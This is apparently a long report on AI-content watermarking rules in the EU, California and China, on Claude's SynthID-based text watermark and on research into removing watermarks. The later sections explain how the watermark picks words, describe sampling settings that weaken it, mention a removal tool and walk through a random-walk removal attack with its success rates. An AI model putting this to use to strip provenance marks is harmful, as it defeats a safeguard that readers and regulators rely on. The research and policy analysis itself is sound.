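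The duty began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission and the member governments had wanted to give older systems until February 2027, and the European Parliament only until November 2. They agreed on the December date in a last-minute deal. OpenAI closed the Sora API between August 2 and December 2, so it never had to bring Sora up to the new standard.

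### The Code at the five control points

The Act requires vendors to embed a mark in most output, regardless of the customer's subscription plan. But there are significant exceptions. As the European Commission interprets the Act, vendors needn't mark source code, captions and other very short outputs, data that only machines read, or technical documents that stay inside a company. They also needn't mark the results of standard editing, including corrected grammar, light polishing and translations.

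The editing exception helps non-native speakers who have ChatGPT tidy up an essay, since the law doesn't require a watermark on the result. It also leaves the vendor to decide which results qualify, because ChatGPT both writes and corrects essays, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement on whether a change was substantial. A vendor that would rather mark less can treat more changes as insubstantial, and outsiders would have trouble seeing where it draws the line.

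The exception for translation is odder, because translating a text can remove its watermark. The Code lists translation into another language and back among the ordinary operations that marks should survive where feasible. Yet if someone has one tool write an essay in English and another translate it into German, the German version needs no mark of its own, so the user can end up with unmarked AI text without either vendor breaking a rule.

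The law is also weak where companies use a model through an API. Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a writing app, and not to the models inside them. The first draft of the Code would have bound model makers too, but the final version only encourages them to help, as Slaughter and May (2026) point out. A start-up that sells a writing app built on OpenAI's model is therefore the "provider" in European law and must ensure the text is marked, while OpenAI can keep leaving the API's watermark off by default. In effect, the API customer holds the first control point, and may want unmarked text even more than OpenAI does.

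The duty's reach beyond the EU is also unclear. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, but the guidelines also apply the duty to vendors elsewhere if people use the output in the EU. If a copywriter in London sells a ChatGPT article to a magazine in Berlin, a regulator could argue that OpenAI should have marked it. The guidelines excuse "incidental" use in the EU only for systems that the vendor doesn't offer there, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT there.

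The Code specifies which kinds of marks to use but is vague about how strong they must be. Images, video, audio and text in a container such as a PDF need two layers: signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens (about 150 words) long. One layer is also enough for closed products, such as a car's navigation system, if the output can't leave the device. Logs and fingerprints are optional and can't replace the required marks.

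The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, sets no minimum detection rate for any medium. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples and test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks. OpenAI's textGrain missed about a fifth of marked 200-token passages on psychology, and the Code does not specify whether that is good enough. The main protection against a deliberately weak watermark is the requirement that vendors keep up with the state of the art, which makes a poor watermark harder to defend once a rival has deployed a better one.

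The Code has few rules about the watermark's key. A vendor can keep it or leave it with the company that supplies the watermark. Authorities can request access to the vendor's marking and detection tools if they give reasons. The Code requires a vendor to hand something over only when it shuts down its own detector without replacing it. The vendor must then give the detector to the authorities so that they can still recognise old content.

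The Code does much more about detectors. Under the guidelines, marking without detection doesn't count as compliance, which avoids the gap in those American bills that would have accepted an undetectable watermark. Signatories must offer a free detector, and the general public must be able to use it if they may see the content. Only vendors with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for detection, and they may charge only people who make very many requests. Every signatory must give journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups unlimited free access. Gemini's limit of about ten image checks a day might be enough for an ordinary viewer, but it wouldn't meet this standard for a newsroom.

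For plain text, however, a vendor may restrict the detector to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable. The Code describes this exception as temporary but sets no end date. OpenAI's closed textGrain detector fits the exception. But the Code's list of experts includes schools and universities, so a vendor can't use the exception to deny access to every teacher. If watermarks were unpopular in large part because students feared getting caught, the Code reduces that fear less than a fully private detector would.

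By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can use a common way of sending queries, a readable label in the file that names the right detector, a shared detector, or something equivalent. Viewers could then check a video without first having to guess which company made it.

European law sets few binding rules for what happens to a file after it leaves the vendor. Vendors' terms of use must forbid customers to tamper with metadata, and their AI tools must, where feasible, keep the metadata of files that users upload for editing. The Code doesn't require these tools to keep other vendors' watermarks, and it only encourages social media platforms to preserve metadata. Slaughter and May find that the Code doesn't make clear whether the vendor whose mark failed or the platform that carried the file would be liable if a bad actor removed the mark from a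 deepfake and spread it widely.

### What a vendor may still sell

The Code's only ban on removal tools is in Measure 1.2. Signatories may not offer, promote or advertise "tools whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" on AI content, so the ban covers only tools with that purpose and only machine-readable markings.

The requirement for "machine-readable" marks doesn't cover visible labels. Measure 1.4 only encourages vendors to include a button that lets users add one. Signatories can't sell files without any machine-readable mark, but the old ChatGPT Pro perk, "download without watermark", would still be lawful if it removed only the logo and left the metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the file. The same goes for Google's setting.

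The word "purpose" leaves out tools that damage marks as a side effect. A signatory can't advertise a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text so that detectors miss it, but it can sell a general rewriting assistant that has the same effect on another vendor's watermark. A thorough rewrite counts as new AI output, so it must carry the assistant's own watermark, which replaces the lost one. Text can still end up unmarked after translation or light editing, which don't require a mark, or after using tools from companies that ignore the rules.

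The ban also binds only those who sign. A company that earns its living from removing marks has little reason to do so.

A vendor can therefore lawfully sell images without a logo, unmarked code, unmarked translations, and API access with the watermark switched off for customers who take on the marking duty themselves. It can also charge more for any of these. The law bans the product that would do most to hide a file's origin, but OpenAI and Google can still charge for removing the logo, which accounted for most of their premium.

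European law makes the "deployer", a business or other professional user of the AI system, responsible for showing a visible label. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes, which on the Commission's broad reading include realistic fake scenes as well as fake people. They must also disclose AI text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The label's main element must be the letters "AI", so a Sora logo or a Gemini sparkle would not be enough. Private individuals who use AI for non-professional purposes have no such duty. If one of them switches off the label and posts a convincing fake for fun, viewers get no warning unless the platform reads the marks.

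### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), but that figure overstates how widely vendors have committed to it. A later version of the Commission's list has 95 signatures on the section for vendors and 192 on the section for deployers, which include the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 95. Google announced its decision in the post *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

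Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI, the maker of Grok, are missing from the vendors' section, as are Kling and Runway, the video generators that were selling cheap label-free plans in June. Their absence doesn't prove they leave output unmarked. Massin names Apple and ElevenLabs as partners in Google's work on SynthID, and Adobe helps steer the C2PA coalition.

A vendor that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 50(2). The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that non-signatories must show compliance by other means, may have to compare their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw by sending a letter from a senior executive.

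### Who checks

Vendors mostly test their own marks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories use internal benchmarks and industry practice. The vendor writes up the results, which the authorities can review, and it may bring in independent experts but doesn't have to. This suits a vendor that might gain from a weak mark, because it picks the test the mark has to pass.

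In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to give the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of vendors that build products on their own models, as the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. The Office can order a company to give access to its systems and explain them, inspect premises in the EU, copy records and appoint outside auditors. National authorities supervise most other vendors, including many start-ups that build on another company's model.

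An inspector with those powers could determine whether the vendor switches the watermark off for some customers or some kinds of request, which outsiders can't do. Anyone may start the process by filing a complaint. A useful complaint needs evidence, and the natural way to get it is a coverage test, in which the complainant buys output as an ordinary customer would and measures what share of it carries the promised mark. This is possible for images wherever the detector is public, but for text the complainant must first get access to the detector from the company under suspicion.

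Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in mid-August that the AI Office was already enforcing the Act, but named no case about marks. The marking duty began only on December 2 for older systems, so their vendors have had almost no time to incur a fine. The Office must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, so a first case against a large vendor would become public.

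### What a fine has to outweigh

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose that a vendor has a turnover of €10 billion and that leaving its output unmarked adds 0.5% to it. No vendor has published such a figure, so the 0.5% is an assumption. The vendor gains €50 million and risks €300 million. On average it loses by cheating only if

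chance of a fine × 3% > 0.5%,

which means a chance above one in six, or about 17%. (The game between two vendors also gave 17%, but from different invented numbers.)

A vendor is fined only if somebody notices the missing marks, the regulator opens a case, and the evidence holds up against the defence that better marking wasn't feasible. If each of these steps has a 50% chance, the chance of a fine is 12.5%, which is less than the 17% needed to make cheating unprofitable.

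The calculation assumes the maximum fine, but the authorities can impose a lower one, for instance because a company has carried out the Code's commitments. A fine of 1% of turnover would deter a vendor only if the chance of being caught exceeded 50%. The calculation also counts only one year's gain. A vendor caught after three years has gained 1.5% of a year's turnover, so even the maximum fine deters only if that chance exceeds 50%.

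Other omissions favour the regulator. If the vendor keeps only half of the extra income as profit, the break-even chance in the one-year case falls to about 8%. The AI Office can also order the vendor to fix its marks, charge it for the cost of the investigation, and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it disobeys. Business customers who rely on the vendor's marks for their own compliance might leave.

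The largest omission is probably the share of a company's turnover that comes from AI. The fine depends on the turnover of the whole group, while the gain comes only from its AI products. If a conglomerate earns 5% of its turnover from AI subscriptions and unmarked output would raise those sales by 2%, it would gain 0.1% of turnover, and a 3.3% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. A specialist that sells only AI video would gain 2% of its turnover from the same increase, so the chance would have to exceed 67%. For small companies the cap is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. The fine therefore gives Google and Microsoft much stronger reasons to comply than it gives a small video generator.

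### California's licensing and platform rules

California's AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 and amended by AB 853, took effect on the same day as the European duty. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Simmons & Simmons, vendors of these systems must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio. The disclosure must include the vendor's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as feasible. These marking rules don't cover text, so OpenAI and Anthropic could satisfy them without watermarking text.

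Visible labels are again optional, but the option belongs to the user. Vendors must offer one, whereas the European Code only encourages them to.

The licensing rule deals with a problem that European law leaves largely to the API customer. A vendor that licenses its system to another company must require it by contract to keep the system's ability to add disclosures. If the vendor learns that the licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Because the deadline runs only from when the vendor finds out, a vendor that wants to keep the licence fee has a reason not to check.

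California is also stricter about what happens after download. From January 1, 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from the content they host, as far as technically feasible. From the same date, sites that host AI systems for others may not knowingly offer ones that omit the required disclosures, which could cover openly released models that no vendor supervises. A year later, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must include an option to embed a hidden disclosure and turn it on by default. If enough devices do this, a file without any mark will become a little more suspicious.

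California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a vendor's missing marks as one continuing violation, a full year would cost $1.8 million. A vendor that gained $50 million by leaving the marks out would still come out ahead, even if it were certain to be caught. If every unmarked image counted as a violation, the penalties would equal the gain at 10,000 images. The deterrent therefore depends on how courts count violations. Only the state's attorney general and certain local authorities can bring a case.

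### Unlabelled output on request in China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025, almost a year before the other two laws. They require vendors to identify content as synthetic and name themselves in the file's metadata. Vendors must also add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse or mislead the public, such as synthetic voices, faces and realistic scenes. The Measures encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them.

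Article 9 lets a vendor omit the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement spells out the user's own duty to label the content. The metadata stays in the file, and the vendor must then keep logs, including who received the output, for at least six months.

This is close to what Google and OpenAI sold to their top subscribers, with logs added. It gives weight to the argument that a vendor can safely give unmarked files to customers it can identify. The logs would help the police trace a fake that surfaces within a few months, but might not help with one that surfaces after a year. The vendor also keeps the logs itself, although a Chinese vendor would find it hard to refuse the authorities access to them.

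The Chinese rules are the strictest of the three on what happens to content after it leaves the vendor. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and label the content for viewers if they find it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the marks, or supply others with tools for doing so. That ban applies to everyone, whereas the European one applies only to companies that have signed the Code. The Measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws, so the deterrence calculation has no Chinese counterpart.

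| | EU (Act and Code) | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which output needs a mark | Audio, images, video and most text | Images, video and audio from large systems | Audio, images, video and text |
| Required marks | Metadata and watermark; watermark alone for plain text | Hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove | Metadata, plus a visible or audible label where content could mislead |
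| Who holds the key | Vendor or its supplier | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Public detector | Free, but vendors may restrict it for plain text | Free | No duty on vendors |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep metadata | No knowing removal from 2027 | Must check metadata and label content |

All three laws leave the key with the vendor, and none requires an independent laboratory to test the marks before a product goes on sale.

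### What vendors had built by August

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the new detectors in August 2026. They chose 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under the Californian law: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the maker of Grok, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

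Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own AI tool. A detector should at least recognise its own company's output, since the vendor controls both the mark and the software that looks for it.

A detector can miss an image because it works badly or because the image never had a mark, and the headline figures don't separate the two. A missing detector wasn't necessarily a breach in Europe, where the deadline for older systems was still months away, but the duty already applied in California. Indicator wrote only of a "seeming contravention" of the law, which is fair, since a company might argue that the law doesn't cover its product. Still, providing a free public detector is the easiest of the new duties for an outsider to check, and more than half of these companies apparently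 hadn't done it on time.

Indicator left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or video. A similar test of text would have been much harder that month because neither Google nor Anthropic had a public text detector.

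## Claude's text watermark and what outsiders can check

Anthropic first told customers about Claude's text watermark on a help page, about a week after the EU's marking duty took effect. Keverenge (2026) reported it on August 11 in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, took the use of a help page instead of a product announcement as a sign that the watermark was about compliance. Anthropic published a fuller explanation on August 14, by which time some customers had cancelled.

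### Nineteen models and a closed detector

Every Claude model launched since August 2 watermarks its text. Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, so the text carries it whether it comes from the Claude app, the API or a cloud service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers cannot turn the watermark off, so a start-up that builds a writing app on a new Claude model has no choice about it, unlike OpenAI's API customers.

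The watermark also applies worldwide, but this may not last. Anthropic said that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region" and that it would keep looking at other approaches. OpenAI limited its default to the EU two months later, so some kind of regional limit is possible. If Anthropic adopts one, a reader in Ohio could lose the watermark without any change in the law.

Anthropic extended the watermark to older models in the autumn. KIberblick's *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026) describes an email notifying API customers that four older models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, would carry the watermark from November 3. By December 3, a day after the EU's deadline for older systems, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, going back to Opus 3.

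Anthropic warns that three settings may make the watermark unreliable on six of these models. One is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, and the other two remove the least likely words from the model's options. The email had already given this warning for two models when the help page did not. It advised customers who rely on the watermark for compliance to leave the settings alone. A customer who would rather have unmarked text can change them instead.

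The promised detection service was in private preview by December. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply for access, as could some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. This limited access fits the Code of Practice's exception for plain text. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for the signed metadata in files, so outsiders can check a picture made with Claude but not a paragraph. On November 20, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for the watermark.

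Even with the detector, a positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text. Claude may have written, translated or heavily edited it.

### How a tournament picks each word

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the Google method that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. Like Aaronson's scheme, it changes only how the server makes the random choice between words. It does so with a knockout tournament. Suppose again that the text so far is "The soup was", and that the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 and "warm" 0.3. A tournament with two rounds could go like this:

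1. The server combines the secret key with the last four tokens. From the result it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate word in each round. Say "hot" gets 0 in both rounds and "warm" gets 1 in both.
2. The server draws four words according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It gets "hot", "warm", "hot" and "hot".
3. It pairs them at random. "Warm" beats "hot" in one match, and "hot" meets another "hot" in the other.
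4. In the second round "warm" beats "hot" again, so the server writes "warm". If the scores had been equal, it would have picked at random.
5. Later, a detector with the key recalculates the scores for every word in the text and takes the average. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher.

Google mostly used 30 rounds in its experiments. Each round adds less signal than the one before, because each uses up some of the model's remaining choice.

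Whether the watermark distorts the text depends on the number of words in each match, and with two it doesn't. In a single round, both words are "hot" in 49% of matches, both are "warm" in 9%, and there is one of each in the other 42%. Over many different contexts, the key favours "hot" as often as "warm", so each wins half of the mixed matches. "Hot" therefore comes out 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as without a watermark.

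With three words per match, 63% of matches are mixed. The key determines the winner more often, which strengthens the signal by half, but "hot" now wins only 67.9% of the time. This is the distorting setting, which makes detection easier but slightly changes the writing. Gemini uses the non-distorting setting. Anthropic's description of its watermark suggests that Claude does too, but Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) points out that the company has not published its exact settings.

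The non-distorting setting keeps the watermark from distorting any single answer. But if someone asks the same question many times, the answers resemble each other more than they otherwise would, because the same key and the same preceding words favour the same word choices.

Code carries little signal because the model has few real choices when writing it. If one candidate has a probability of 99%, fewer than 2% of matches are mixed. The signal per word is then about 21 times weaker than in the soup example, and a detector would need roughly 450 times as much text to reach the same confidence. The model has more freedom in variable names and comments than in syntax, where a wrong bracket breaks the program.

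Even in ordinary prose, many words have no real alternative. In a sample paragraph of 55 words, Every counts eight places where another word would have worked just as well.

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the tournament has no effect. According to Dathathri and colleagues, the method works at any higher temperature. The problem with the six older Claude models is therefore probably in how Anthropic added the watermark to them.

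### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Google tested its text watermark by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then comparing how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

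That test was very large, but Google ran it and published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check it. A thumbs rating is also a crude measure, more likely to reveal a wrong answer than slightly duller prose. Google supported the result with a smaller study, for which it did publish the data. In that study, people compared answers that its open model Gemma gave to 3,000 questions and saw no significant difference in quality.

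Anthropic cites both Google studies in support of its own watermark. For Claude itself, it says only that internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and gives no figures.

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the comparison independently. They applied Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distorting setting, to two small downloadable models because outsiders can't get the same Claude model to answer with and without the watermark on demand.

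Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. Two answers, one with the watermark and one without, used the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. The third had no watermark and a different seed, to show how much two unwatermarked answers differ by chance. The models also attempted 364 programming problems under the same three conditions, ten times each.

Before starting, the researchers decided which results would count as negligible differences. These were a difference of up to 5% in perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text), a win rate between 45% and 55% when an AI judge compared answers blind, and a difference of up to five percentage points in the share of programs that passed their tests.

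| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Perplexity change from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of watermarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that passed, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
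| Chance that a marked program outscores an unmarked one | 55% | 57% |

The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new random seed did. This is good evidence for what both vendors say about the method, and it comes from people who sell neither product.

On code, Gemma's pass rate did not fall, but Llama's fell by 3.1 percentage points, and a new seed caused no comparable drop. Nemecek and colleagues put the loss at "at most three points", which is a little generous, since the margin of error extended just past their five-point limit. The non-distorting setting preserves the model's probabilities only on average over many keys and contexts, so another key might have given a different figure. The result gives some support to programmers who worried about their code, but it comes from one small model.

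The detection rates are low. Nemecek and colleagues set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text, and it missed 61 of every 100 marked passages of about 150 words. OpenAI's figure for its own watermark at that length was about 80%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest scoring rule, though Google also offers a trained detector. Claude's detector may do better, or it may do worse because more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

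The detector did barely better than chance on code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. On this evidence, watermarking code does little harm to the programmer but rarely helps anyone tell where the code came from.

### Who could settle each claim

Nemecek and colleagues collected contested claims from users and vendors and sorted them by what it would take to settle each one. They separated claims about the watermarking method from claims about the products that use it. Their experiment tests the method, but Claude's watermark could use a different strength or different exceptions.

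Anyone can use public tools to measure how SynthID-Text affects an open model's writing, or how much editing the watermark survives. For Claude itself, public tools are enough to check only one of Anthropic's assurances, that the watermark adds no hidden characters and no extra billed tokens. Users can inspect the text character by character and read the token counts, and their findings agree with Anthropic's claim.

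Outsiders need the vendor's help to check other claims. Matched answers from Claude, with and without the watermark, would show whether the watermark affects Claude's writing. A detector that reports a score instead of a yes or no would show how much editing removes the watermark and how often the detector flags human writing that Claude only corrected. The researchers note that a vendor could produce matched answers by changing one setting, so a vendor that doesn't provide them is choosing not to.

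The November extension gave outsiders a rough substitute. Opus 4.7 wrote unmarked text before November 3 and marked text afterwards, so anyone who had saved its earlier answers to a fixed set of prompts could have run the prompts again and compared the answers. But Anthropic may have changed other things in the meantime, and only Anthropic could rule that out.

Checking the remaining claims requires institutions that don't exist yet. Released text can't show how a company assigns its keys, so somebody has to inspect its systems, and no organisation accredits auditors for this. There is also no agreed test for detectors. Existing benchmarks differ in passage length, in the edits they include and in the rate of false alarms they allow, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to appoint auditors and demand access, which partly fills the gap,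 but it would still have to choose a test.

### One key or one per customer

Many users suspected that the watermark secretly identified them. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat.

SynthID-Text, as Google published it, puts nothing about the user into the text. But a vendor could give each customer a different key, then trace a leaked memo by running the detector with each key until one matched. The memo would contain no name or number, and someone without the keys couldn't tell from the text whether the vendor used a separate key for each customer or one key for everyone.

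*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) presents a scheme that traces text to individual users even when several of them work together to avoid it. Its example is a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims won't check for a watermark, but investigators might want to know whose account wrote the messages. Anthropic's assurance is therefore about a choice it says it has made, and the technology would let it choose differently.

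But tracing a text to a customer would take a lot of text. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. If each had its own key, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly match any given text to about 3,000 of them. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the false-positive rate for each key would have to be about 1 in 30 million, which takes roughly five times as much text as a 1% rate. A vendor might therefore be able to trace a long report but not a short email. A vendor that logs its customers' chats could search those instead, so it has less reason to build such a system than users may fear.

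Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones. That is right for any single text, but may be slightly too strong as a general rule. With a fixed key, the same preceding words always favour the same choices of next word, so someone with two accounts could ask the same question thousands of times from each and compare the word counts. A consistent difference would suggest different keys or different versions of the model. But the vendor could obscure the difference by rotating its keys, and matching counts would not prove that all customers share a key, because the vendor could keep separate keys for just the few it wanted to watch.

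### Exemptions that nobody can see

Anthropic says "the watermark isn't applied" where code or facts must be exact. This could mean that the tournament runs as usual but has no alternatives to choose between, or that the software turns the watermark off whenever one next word is probable enough. Nemecek and colleagues call such a threshold an entropy cutoff, and point out that a vendor has good reason to use one, because it avoids complaints about broken code and gives up only a signal that was barely detectable. No vendor discloses whether it has a cutoff, where it is set or how much output falls below it.

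Suppose a researcher with access to the detector has Claude write 1,000 long essays and 1,000 long contracts, and the detector finds the watermark in 90% of the essays and 30% of the contracts. The researcher couldn't tell from these results whether the vendor had exempted legal text or the watermark was harder to embed in contracts because they are full of stock phrases. A coverage test could expose more obvious exemptions, such as a customer whose long, inventive stories never carry the watermark, but the researcher would need text from that customer's account and the vendor's permission to use the detector.

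Nemecek and colleagues assume that the law requires code to be marked like other text, but the Commission's guidelines exempt source code, so leaving it unmarked is probably lawful. Keeping the cutoff secret matters more for formulaic writing without an exemption, such as routine business reports. The secrecy is also hard to justify on security grounds, because disclosing the cutoff would reveal nothing about the key, and the known ways of removing a watermark don't depend on knowing it.

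### Google by the same standard

Google has been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024, and outsiders can't verify its claims about the deployed product either. Google has published more about quality, including a full description of the method, open-source code and results from its live product, while Anthropic has published only a sentence about internal tests. Anthropic has been specific about coverage, listing models and warning about the six that may fail. Both companies decide who may use their text detectors, and neither has published matched answers or let an outside auditor inspect its keys. These reasons for distrusting Claude's watermark therefore apply equally to Gemini's.

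The public reacted differently to Claude's watermark than to the same technology in Gemini, which has a billion users. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon*, an article for IBM (Bergmann, 2026), found "essentially zero controversy" over Gemini's watermark. The reactions may have differed partly because Google presented its watermark in a scientific journal, while Anthropic told its customers directly and promised a detection service.

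### The cancellations of August 2026

From Monday, August 10, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled Claude because of the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four of them. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider report, describes Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that the watermark would remain even if Claude only translated a text, checked its spelling, corrected citations or summarised a few paragraphs. He planned to move to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, also cancelled mainly because of the watermark, according to an excerpt on Slashdot.

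Villarroya was right that translations carry the watermark. Anthropic confirms this and explains that Claude chooses every word, although European law doesn't require the mark on translations. The fear about spelling corrections is mostly unfounded, because only the corrected words could carry any signal. Anthropic does warn on its help page that proofread text can carry a mark, and Axios repeated the warning to press offices that use Claude to tidy up their drafts. Outsiders can't yet measure how often this happens.

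Bergmann argues that the watermark is not a "scarlet letter", because nobody can see it without Anthropic's detector. That is some comfort to a novelist but less to a student, since educational organisations can apply for the detector. IBM also has an interest in reassuring people, because it develops language models and has signed the Code.

Most complaints that watermarks spoil code are unlikely to have come from experience. Models launched before August 2 did not carry the watermark until later, and most people who cancelled in that first week had probably used those models.

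An early headline on TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* quoted a prediction that Claude would soon start "hemorrhaging customers". Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no upward trend in cancellations. It said this within days of the announcement, only it has the figures, and people can use a product less without cancelling. But Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark*, written for businesses that watch customer losses closely, also found no evidence of a significant loss.

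This was close to the situation OpenAI had asked ChatGPT users about in its 2023 survey. For eight weeks, until OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October, Claude's text was watermarked and its rival ChatGPT's was not. If Claude's customers had cut back at anything like the 30% rate in that survey, there would probably have been much more evidence of it than dozens of posts. The fear of losing users, which was one reason OpenAI didn't release its watermark earlier, now looks exaggerated, at least where the vendor can point to a law that will soon bind its rivals too.

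Some users looked for a way to remove the watermark instead. Nemecek and colleagues found claims in the same online discussions that it was trivially easy to remove and that it was impossible to escape. In published tests, the signal usually survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite, which contradicts both claims. Within a week of the announcement, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a removal tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

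## How well watermarks withstand users who want them gone

Researchers were testing ways to remove watermarks years before the tool on GitHub appeared. Their tests start with watermarked content and an adversary, someone like a customer, who wants to keep the content but remove the mark. The adversary's success rate depends mostly on how much the content may change and who can check the result.

### The impossibility theorem

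A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good a response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and that a series of these quality-preserving changes can turn any good response into any other.

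Suppose a student has a watermarked essay and wants an unmarked one that would get the same grade. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. The student changes a few words at random.
2. If the new version is still as good as the original, the student keeps it. If not, the student goes back one version and tries another change.
3. After enough rounds the essay has wandered so far that it no longer depends on where it started. Mathematicians call this a random walk that has mixed.
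4. The key played no part in any of these changes, so the final essay is no more likely to match it than an essay by a person. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text would flag this essay about 1% of the time.

The student doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which watermark the vendor uses. The basic version of the theorem guarantees success only about half as often as step 4 suggests, because its assumptions cover only essays of at least median quality. Against a detector that wrongly flags 10% of unmarked text, it guarantees success about 45% of the time. If the assumptions also hold for weaker essays, that rises to nearly 90%.

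The attack would fail on content that nobody can change without spoiling it, such as the answer to an equation. But the vendor couldn't watermark that content either, because watermarking also requires several acceptable responses to choose between.

The theorem gives no figure for how long the walk takes. It also allows the meaning to change, since the new essay only has to earn the same grade. That is enough for a student, but someone who wants to spread a particular fake photograph needs it to keep showing the same thing.

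Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three published text watermarks, using short news passages from the language model Llama 2. They measured how many standard deviations each passage scored above unmarked text, with 1.645 as the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The attack lowered the average scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals only slightly. With averages so close to the threshold, some passages probably still counted as marked. Zhang and colleagues concede that the attack is "not very efficient" and that weaker watermarks remain useful against people who make little effort.

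Two years later, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. They ran walks of up to 1,000 steps, then asked an AI model which of two starting texts each edited text came from. With stronger models handling the hard cases, the answers were correct in all 4,555 tests, so the walks had not mixed. The best AI judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings. The walks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and about 10% of the time after people rejected the texts that had got worse.

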